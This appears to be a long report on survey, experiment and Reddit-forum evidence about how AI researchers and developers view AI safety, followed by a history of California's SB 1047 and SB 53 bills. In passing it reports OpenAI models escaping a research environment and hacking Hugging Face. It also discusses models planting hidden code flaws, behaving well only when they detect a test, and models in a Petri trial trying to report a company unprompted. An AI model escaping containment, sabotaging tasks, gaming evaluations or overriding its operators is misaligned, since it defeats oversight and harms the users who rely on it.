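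In another, more striking comparison by Field, 15% of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off AIs, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group was only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, of whom about four agreed. The seven safety researchers presumably all knew the term, and their average rating of 1.29 is so low that none of them can have agreed with the statement. Leaving them out raises the share of the first group who agreed from 15% to about 20%. That is still about half the figure for the others, but in groups this small the difference could be chance.

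Even a solid correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about AI would not show whether one leads to the other. Someone who becomes worried about AI has a reason to read about it, and so learns the terms. Joining a safety fellowship could also both strengthen the worry and teach the terms. The same doubt applies to the AI Impacts survey, where people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of extinction risk than those who had thought little about them.

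A sceptic could also use Field's data to make the opposite accusation, that fear of AI comes from not understanding how it works, because the safety researchers knew the standard machine-learning concepts slightly less well than other respondents. Field attributes this to safety researchers thinking about future systems, not existing ones. Seniority may also matter, since the academics had the most professional experience and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship. The test scores are therefore weak evidence for either accusation.

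### Can reading or conversation change minds?

An experiment can avoid the problem of reverse causation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and repeated the nine statements afterwards:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarises the case for worrying about alignment.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, which focuses mainly on ones other than AI.
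- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of rapid AI progress in the near future.
- A WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Participants became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the shifts were too small for Field to rule out chance. They rated Russell's text the most convincing. Field suggests that people were defending settled worldviews, which fits poorly with the idea that they simply lacked information. But the experiment was a weak test of either explanation. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't make someone familiar with a literature. The written comments are more informative. Several respondents objected to extrapolating from trend lines, and someone could hold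 that objection after reading everything alignment researchers have written.

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment. The researchers were split on the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Some of those who disagreed expected normal AI development to solve the problem or testing to catch it before release, and others thought that alignment didn't need to be perfect.

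Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of those Gates followed up with reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence here that explanation can make a difference. However, Gates had no comparison group, participants were reporting to their interviewer, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean greater concern.

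Gates and Burns had 28 machine-learning researchers rate introductory texts and talks in a separate pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022). The researchers preferred technical material by machine-learning authors and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. Blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked last, although the essays were popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and supplies much of AI safety's funding. Field says these findings came from the interviews, but they came from the smaller pilot group.

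Readers of the pilot noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so they may have ranked well because researchers found little in them to dispute. Gates and Burns measured how much people liked, agreed with and learned from each item, but not whether it changed their minds. Still, the complaints suggest that some researchers objected to the kind of argument they were offered. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warned young effective altruists against assuming that researchers would respond to the same arguments they had.

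### Sceptics who had done the reading

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the strongest evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation. In April and May 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this. By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

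Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, so they do not represent machine-learning researchers. The institute had also recruited people who disagreed strongly, who may be unusually hard to persuade. But the sceptics show that someone can understand the case for AI risk and remain unconvinced. They also saw some danger in AI, with a median forecast of a 30% chance that it would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years.

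The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. All the surveys and interviews described here took place before OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026. If doubters needed evidence more than an explanation of alignment terms, incidents like that one should change more minds than an introductory essay.

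### Objections to the culture and the framing

Some outsiders know the field and object to how it works. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examine four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people need to understand how the community joins its moral convictions to its factual claims before they can evaluate those claims.

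*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists shared jargon among what Ahmed and colleagues think are the sources of the community's influence. This suggests another explanation for Field's correlation. People may learn terms such as "instrumental convergence" by joining a community that already worries about AI. People who know the terms would then tend to be more worried, even if the literature had persuaded nobody.

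Ahmed and colleagues studied the community and did not measure what outsiders think of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a few individual views. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likened academics' old suspicion of alignment to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how models compute their answers, ignore mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. They also see a lack of familiarity, but on the alignment side. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, so it is hardly hostile to the field. But the article quotes only a few academics, so we can't tell from it how common the complaint is.

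Other critics object to how people define AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that presenting the field as a project to prevent extinction may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who reject the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found through searches that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and only a few discussed existential risk directly.

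Their choice of search terms helped produce that result. They searched for AI papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary work on reliability, and they left out the online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their thinking. They also offer no survey evidence that the extinction framing puts people off. But their review exposes a limit of Field's test. A researcher who has spent years making classifiers robust to bad data has done safety work by their definition, but could still score close to zero on Field's alignment terms.

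A broader definition would not be enough for some scholars. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, call the field's technical agenda inadequate and argue that limiting AI's dangers requires studying the societies that use AI as well as the systems themselves. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the AI safety community has deep ties to eugenics, and objects that frontier labs write their safety frameworks internally instead of through democratic deliberation. These critics cite the literature they reject, so a better introduction to its concepts is unlikely to satisfy them.

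AI ethics and AI safety researchers may be closer intellectually than the hostility between them suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about risks from future capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An ethics researcher who has never heard of scalable oversight may still be working on a problem that alignment researchers want solved.

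## What software developers say in surveys and on forums

Most software developers publish no research, so the surveys of AI researchers missed them. Two large surveys from 2026 show how developers feel about AI and how far they trust it at work, but the results have little bearing on alignment research. More direct evidence comes from a study of a Reddit forum, where some members described safety as a cover for regulatory capture.

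### Opinion of AI and of AI tools

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,463 developers between July 5 and September 5, and 4,866 of them rated their overall opinion of AI on a nine-point scale. The accompanying essay, by the researcher Miranda Heath, reports that 49% were positive and 42% negative. The published counts differ slightly, at 49.8% positive, 39.3% negative and 10.9% neutral.

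Fewer than one in ten respondents chose "100% negative" or "100% positive", and 35% chose neutral or one of the two answers next to it. Heath nonetheless calls these views "heavily polarised".

In October 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published a much larger survey, *Developer Survey 2026*, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. It asked about AI tools at work, and opinion was considerably more favorable.

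| | State of Devs | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents judged | AI overall | Using AI tools at work |
| Number of answers | 4,866 | 14,428 |
| Positive | 49.8% | 62.0% |
| Neutral | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Negative | 39.3% | 21.5% |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap, since a programmer can enjoy using a coding assistant and still think AI is bad for the world. The samples also differ. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors to the site are more likely to take part. Fewer than half of Stack Overflow's respondents answered the question about attitudes. Those who use AI every day were more favourable than the rest, at 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). If heavy users were readier to answer questions about AI,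 the 62% overstates how favourable developers in general are.

### Trusting a tool and trusting its maker

Stack Overflow also asked how much respondents trusted the output of AI tools. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. 6.6% trusted it for important decisions too, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work.

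Stack Overflow adds the first four groups together and reports that 87% have some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI output. Most of the rise in trust could come from the new answer options. A programmer who checks every line the model writes might have chosen distrust in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind.

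Developers who trust a model's output only after checking it are mostly trusting their own check. They can read and run the code to see whether it does what they asked. A frontier lab's safety work concerns behavior that customers can seldom check this way, such as whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage a task when it expected to get away with it.

Suppose a coding model plants a hidden flaw once in every 100,000 tasks, and a programmer gives it 50 tasks a day for 250 days a year. Even a programmer who checks everything perfectly has about an 88% chance of finding no planted flaw that year. Across a million such programmers, the model would plant about 125,000 flaws. Most of the programmers would have good reason to be pleased with the tool, but their satisfaction would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

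Distrust of a model's output is an equally poor guide to what developers think of alignment research. A programmer may find a model's code full of mistakes and still admire the lab's alignment research, because the mistakes can come from a lack of skill rather than misaligned goals. Another may distrust the output because they have read about alignment research on models that behave well only when they detect signs of a test.

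Product preferences are also a poor measure of trust in safety work. Stack Overflow found that about as many respondents used Anthropic's models as OpenAI's, and slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most loved coding assistant in another developer survey. But a programmer could pay for Claude Code and still agree with David Sacks that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable rules.

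Researchers who study developers have also concentrated on whether AI tools are accurate. *Concerns beyond accuracy of AI output*, from Google's DORA research programme on software delivery, notes that this focus has drawn attention away from developers' other worries about AI.

### The risks developers worry about

Greif's figures come from State of Web Dev AI, a survey by the organisers of State of Devs that asked which general AI risks concerned developers most. Job loss came first. Military use also ranked high, which Greif connects to news at the time about the Pentagon's use of AI. The environmental impact of data centres was another common worry. The survey had 7,258 respondents, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, and the organisers warn that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it.

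The answers a survey offers affect its results as much here as in the surveys of researchers. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked people in technology jobs, including designers and product managers, how AI might affect their careers. Only 22% worried about losing their job to AI, while 51% worried about having to do more work for the same pay. Job loss can therefore rank near the bottom of a list of career worries even when it tops a list of AI's dangers to society.

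Developers who mainly fear for their jobs have no obvious reason to welcome or resent alignment research. Successful alignment could make the threat to jobs worse, because employers would be more willing to replace a programmer with a model that reliably does what they intend. Many developers may not think alignment solves any problem they have.

In *The AI Anxiety Draft*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast Working Code, the hosts discussed the same question about AI risks, which they attributed to State of Devs. The episode's description lists military use, a flood of low-quality AI content and the possibility that AI tools make people stupider. The notes also link to an account of the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so the hosts knew about it.

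Some distrust of safety claims may be part of a broader cynicism. In Devographics' survey, 2,700 people said they had recently felt more cynical about their work or industry. A cynical programmer might dismiss a lab's warning about AI just as they would dismiss a manager's promise that nobody will lose their job to it, without having any opinion of the research behind the warning.

### How researchers have studied the forums

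Forum posts show what developers argue about when they aren't choosing from a survey's list of answers. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) gathered about 230,000 posts on generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They paid crowd workers to label a sample of 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Five workers labelled each post, and the team kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. AI models then labelled the rest of the collection.

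Attitudes were hard to judge from a post. All five workers agreed on only a quarter of the posts the team kept. They scored 0.42 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Trust was slightly more common than distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. The most common reason for either was personal experience of using AI, which is a sensible basis for judging whether a chatbot is useful but a weak one for judging rare failures like the planted flaws described above. The team coded opinions of the companies as a separate reason but had no category for opinions of safety research.

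As an example of distrust, the paper quotes a post complaining that GPT-4 no longer follows instructions. People can therefore care about alignment without mentioning the field.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Hostility to safety rules might be stronger there than on any other forum. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They sorted the posts into 56 topics with software, picked 23 topics that bore on their research questions, and took the posts with the most comments. Removing irrelevant posts left 134, though the paper's summary statistics give 124.

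One researcher coded the discussions, and the rest of the team met regularly to question the coding and settle disagreements. This method, called thematic analysis, is good for finding which arguments people make and how they fit together, but it doesn't show how many people accept each one.

### Safety as a front for capture

Lee and colleagues report that critics on r/LocalLLaMA saw "safety" as "a strategic front for regulatory capture" and believed the real aims were a monopoly over data and centralised control. These critics objected to rules such as the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047 bill and thought such rules were incompatible with releasing a model openly. The paper does not give the share of members who agreed.

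The same community did not mind companies making money from open models. Members knew that Meta gained commercially when outside developers built tools and new versions around its Llama models. They did not consider this motive for releasing the models malicious as long as both sides benefited. By that standard, members might welcome a free alignment tool from a frontier lab while opposing a law that the same lab supports.

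Some members also argued that companies release model weights partly as a political tactic to make legislation harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once anyone can have a copy. On this view, open developers can serve their own interests by releasing weights to escape safety rules, just as closed labs accused of regulatory capture can by supporting those rules.

Some members attributed the power of the largest companies to the cost of training models and the data that OpenAI collects from ChatGPT users, rather than to regulation. These advantages would remain even if every safety bill failed, so the dominance of a few companies does not by itself show that safety rules protect them.

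Members also had practical reasons to defend open models. Some disliked it when a company changed its model without notice and broke their software. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest paid service. People who would lose these advantages if open models were restricted have a reason to doubt the case for restriction.

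### What the complaints are aimed at

The table sorts the main complaints that Lee and colleagues report from r/LocalLLaMA by target, and lists the kind of evidence that would help settle each one.

| Target | Complaint | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The research | Safety filters make models less useful | How often models refuse harmless requests |
| The company | It changes models without notice and profits from users' data | Its record of changes and its terms on data |
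| The risk claim | Criminals will exist with or without open models | How much more harm open models let them do |
| The law | Open developers can't comply, and bans would create a black market | The bill's wording, and where people get models after a ban |

The accusation of regulatory capture concerns both the company and the law, and it could be true even if the alignment research behind the law was excellent. Critics who call "safety" itself a front go further and extend their distrust of the company to the research.

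Developers who equate alignment with censorship are usually objecting to models that refuse requests. Members of r/LocalLLaMA called the filters on commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. Many turned to "uncensored" open models, which other users had retrained to refuse less, and used them for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play.

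Alignment research covers far more than refusals, but these members have noticed a real difficulty. When a model refuses a request, its developer and its user often want different things, and the model follows the developer. Companies also use similar training methods to make models follow instructions and to make them refuse. A member who retrains a model to stop refusing removes a safeguard, but also makes the model follow the user's intentions more closely, which is one sense of alignment.

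Alignment researchers can also share the complaint about models that override people for no good reason. In Anthropic's first Petri trial, some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Tests that expose this kind of behaviour are useful to programmers who are tired of unnecessary refusals.

A developer who dismisses a lab's safety report as marketing is attacking the company's honesty or its choice of which results to publish. Members of r/LocalLLaMA raised a similar objection to benchmark scores. When someone posted impressive results for a model, experienced users suspected that the tasks had been chosen to make it look good, and others reported that highly praised models had failed their own tests. Members also thanked people who compiled evaluation results for many models. These evaluations measured performance, not safety, but outsiders could check a suspect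 safety report in a similar way by repeating its tests, if the lab gave them enough access to the model.

The forum's argument that criminals will always exist is weaker than its supporters think, because supporters of regulation need only believe that open models would let criminals do more harm. The argument holds if a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine, but not if a model would let an unskilled person do what previously required an expert.

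The black-market argument is about security. Members said they trusted files from Hugging Face and GitHub but not "a random torrent", a file shared between strangers' computers with no company checking it. A ban could expose the remaining users to tampered models. It could also sharply reduce the number of users, because many would not bother with an unofficial source. Whether the ban did more good than harm would depend on which effect was larger. The members' prediction is untested.

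Alignment researchers and open-model developers share an interest in access to model weights. Research that Lee and colleagues review shows that people with a model's weights can examine its inner workings more thoroughly and find weaknesses in its safeguards that outsiders would miss. Someone worried about misalignment can accept this argument for open models. But the same access allows users to remove the safety training, so the argument doesn't settle whether a company should release a particular model's weights.

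### How far forums represent developers

Anyone can join r/LocalLLaMA, and Lee and colleagues describe its members as a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry, so an anonymous comment there may not come from a software developer. Members also chose a forum devoted to running open models, so the capture charge is probably more common among them than among programmers in general.

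The study's sample leans further towards argument, because the team chose busy threads for their greater amount of discussion, and controversy is one thing that makes threads busy. The sampled threads averaged 119 comments, compared with about 14 per post in the whole collection. The 5,647 people who commented in the sample were about 9% of everyone who commented on the forum in that period, and at least half of them commented only once.

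Voting can exaggerate the effect. On Reddit, comments with more upvotes tend to appear near the top, where more people see them and vote again. This can put a blunt accusation above a qualified answer. Votes also don't record people's reasons, so a joke about censorship may collect upvotes from people who found it funny but have no view on alignment.

Devographics' survey shows how much forums could misrepresent developers' opinions if people with moderate views don't post. Half of those surveyed had a positive opinion of AI and fewer than four in ten had a negative one, but strong negative opinions outnumbered strong positive ones. If only people who chose one of the two most extreme answers on either side posted on a forum, 57% of those posting would be negative about AI, and a reader would conclude that most developers dislike it.

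Events also affect forum posts and survey answers. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that trust shifted around model releases, and military use of AI might have ranked lower in Greif's survey if the Pentagon had not been in the news. A count of hostile comments in the week of a disputed bill would reflect that week more than developers' settled views. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting almost two years of discussion, but their data end in January 2025. The data therefore can't show whether members still thought safety was a front for capture after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site many of them trusted for downloads.

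## California's AI safety bills and the developers who fought them, 2024 and 2025

The "kill switch" that members of r/LocalLLaMA objected to came from SB 1047, a bill that San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. Companies, researchers and open-source groups sent letters throughout, and Wiener revised the text several times, so readers can compare what developers asked for with what they got.

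### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that 10²⁶ calculations was about ten times the amount used to train any existing model. People who fine-tuned a covered model, training it further on new data, became responsible for a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Wiener later added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

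A late draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". The draft defined critical harm as mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses, or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

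If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages.

### Shutdown and modified copies

Open-weight developers had some reason to fear the shutdown duty as Wiener first wrote it. The blogger thezvi quotes the early wording in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. It covered all copies and derivatives on computers "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". Read literally, "a person" could be anyone who had downloaded the model. Wiener said he never intended this, and in May he told developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the duty ended once they had released a model openly. In June the Assembly committee limited the duty to copies that the developer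 controls.

Critics continued to object to the kill switch after the bill's wording had changed. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune (2024) that a kill switch would hold back students and researchers who depend on open-weight models, and called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI. By then no university would have had to build a switch into a model it downloaded.

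Responsibility for modified copies was a harder problem, and the committee doubted that the June version was workable. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used. But under the June version, the original developer remained responsible until that person had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training.

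In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, objected mainly to making developers liable for other people's misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In an earlier letter to the legislature, sent in July, Anthropic (2024) agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, since users can remove the safety training.

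In August, Wiener amended the bill to require "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm. Developers still had to test what could happen after someone removed the safeguards. Law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open code cannot realistically track what others change.

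Most open-source developers would never have spent $100 million on a model, so the bill would have affected them indirectly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that liability would lead companies such as Meta to stop releasing weights, depriving startups of models they could not afford to train themselves. The bill never took effect, so nobody can check that forecast.

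### How the two sides lined up

Some of the best-known researchers in the field disagreed about the bill. Ng, Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported it. Bengio (2024) answered Li in Fortune nine days after her article. Wiener told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

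Employees did not always share their employer's view of the bill either. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that people at those three companies signed a letter supporting the bill, which their employers had criticised. Professors at the University of California, Berkeley, led an opposing *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom for a veto and gathered 228 signatures. The signatories of both letters were self-selected, so neither letter shows what most researchers thought.

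Alignment organisations publicly supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it, and the committee's June list of registered supporters includes Redwood Research, FAR AI and a training programme for alignment researchers. Developers who disliked the bill could easily have come to dislike alignment research as well.

The registered opponents were nearly all trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and an alliance of fuel retailers. No open-source foundation or academic body appears on the list. When the committee explained why the shutdown requirement alarmed "the open-source community", it quoted the Chamber of Commerce. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote on their own behalf in August, asking for changes and saying they supported effective regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that open-source developers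 often side with, had registered in June as willing to support the bill if it was amended.

The company and academic campaigns also shared language. In an open letter quoted by Fortune in July, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. The professors' September letter repeats that sentence almost word for word. The professors may well have believed it, but their letter is not fully independent evidence of what academics thought.

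### Whose objections changed the bill

The June revision is the best evidence that open-source developers influenced the bill. In May, before Anthropic's letter, Wiener wrote that he had been meeting people from the open-source community and was considering new definitions of covered and derivative models. The committee then narrowed the shutdown duty and reserved a seat for an open-source representative on the board that would oversee the law. Wiener later said that the bill had changed in response to open-source criticism, as TIME reported. The shutdown change was an easy concession, since he maintained that it only clarified his original meaning.

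Another early change, a minimum of $100 million in spending, helped small developers more. The first version also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models trained with 10²⁶ calculations, so cheaper models could have qualified as training methods improved. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener said he had added the minimum out of concern for startups, and complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal.

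By August, several groups wanted the same things, as a comparison of the letters with the amendments shows.

| August amendment | Who had asked for something similar |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Anthropic; the Mozilla group wanted limits on its discretion |
| Set a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Anthropic |
| Replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" | The Mozilla group wanted a clearer standard; Anthropic proposed judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe |
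| Remove the penalty of perjury for false statements | Anthropic and the startup incubator Y Combinator |
| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing | Anthropic; Calvin credits startups and larger companies |

The $10 million floor protected open source, as Calvin said, but Anthropic had proposed a floor of $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if that was higher, three weeks earlier. In Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for other groups, including the open-source community. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* noted that Wiener had adopted many of Anthropic's changes but still called the result "a kind of purgatory for open models".

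Wiener did not make all the changes Anthropic wanted. He kept the duty on cloud providers to identify large customers and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to collateral damage until late in the process. It warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophe.

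Opposition in the legislature grew even as Senator Scott Wiener weakened the bill. The state Senate first passed it 32–1, but the final Senate vote was 29–9. Between those votes, in August, the Assembly passed it 49–15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office. The campaign against the bill probably changed some votes, but the totals don't show whether developers or companies did more of the persuading.

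### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

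Newsom's veto message did not mention open source, but his argument about risky uses resembles one that some developers had made. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (April 2024), the small research lab Answer.AI had urged lawmakers to regulate the use of AI in fields such as healthcare. The Chamber of Commerce made the same argument in June, and the message does not indicate which of them, if either, Newsom had in mind. His point about smaller models would have pleased few open-weight developers, because it suggests regulating more of them.

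Technical critics' clearest route to the governor was through Congress. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other House members from California had sided with Li. They urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked legislators for the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

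OpenAI (2024) also cited these politicians in its letter opposing the bill, and a coalition of industry groups argued in CCIA (2024) that the liability rules would stop developers from releasing large open models. Newsom could therefore have heard the open-source argument from a professor, a member of Congress or a trade association. Technical critics helped make his veto easier to defend, but it is unknown whether he would have signed the bill without them.

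### Did the frontier labs want this law?

Some opponents thought the bill would protect the largest companies. Li told Bloomberg Law that it "might protect the Big Tech" (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that special treatment for models built on existing ones would entrench incumbents. a16z (2024) told Wiener that the bill favoured closed models.

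Most of the companies that were supposed to benefit from the bill opposed it. OpenAI formally opposed it and asked for federal rules instead. In letters quoted by Local News Matters, Google said the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. Meta had the most obvious commercial reason to object, because it released open-weight models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

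Elon Musk backed the bill, though he called the decision "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI was trying to catch up with the leaders, so a simple theory of regulatory capture, in which incumbents want regulation and newcomers resist it, would have predicted that he would oppose the bill. Musk may have expected the law to slow his rivals, or he may have meant what he said about the risk to the public.

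Anthropic fits the charge better. It refused to support the original bill, then told Newsom in August that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. The company already had a safety policy much like the one SB 1047 would have required, so complying would have been relatively easy. Its July proposal also made developers share liability for a catastrophe that someone else had partly caused, if a poor safety protocol had contributed. This would be a greater burden for a company that released its model weights than for one that could monitor its users and cut them off.

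Other parts of Anthropic's proposal would have weakened any barrier to entry. The minimum threshold for fine-tuning spared smaller companies, and abolishing the Frontier Model Division removed a regulator that a large firm might have hoped to influence. OpenAI also kept its leading models closed and already had a voluntary safety framework. It too had low compliance costs and a chance to burden open rivals, but it opposed the bill. Commercial interest alone therefore does not explain Anthropic's position, though a company that markets itself on safety may value such a law more than its competitors do.

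### SB 53

The technical critics may have had more influence after the veto than before it. Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group on how to regulate frontier models. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, independent checks and incident reporting. Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53, so Li, a leading opponent of his first bill, helped shape the thinking behind the second. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

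| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Release | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Developer publishes its safety framework and test information |
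| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Wiener narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. An early analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a $100 million revenue threshold, added to avoid overburdening startups, and a shutdown provision under which developers only had to disclose whether they could shut their models down. A later analysis by the same committee lists further changes "to address opposition concerns". Wiener raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped audits that would have begun in 2030 and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions.

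Resistance was weaker mainly because the law required less. An open-weight developer could comply by publishing documents and reporting incidents, without controlling what other people did with its model. Some trade groups still objected, but they could no longer argue that the bill would make open releases impossible.

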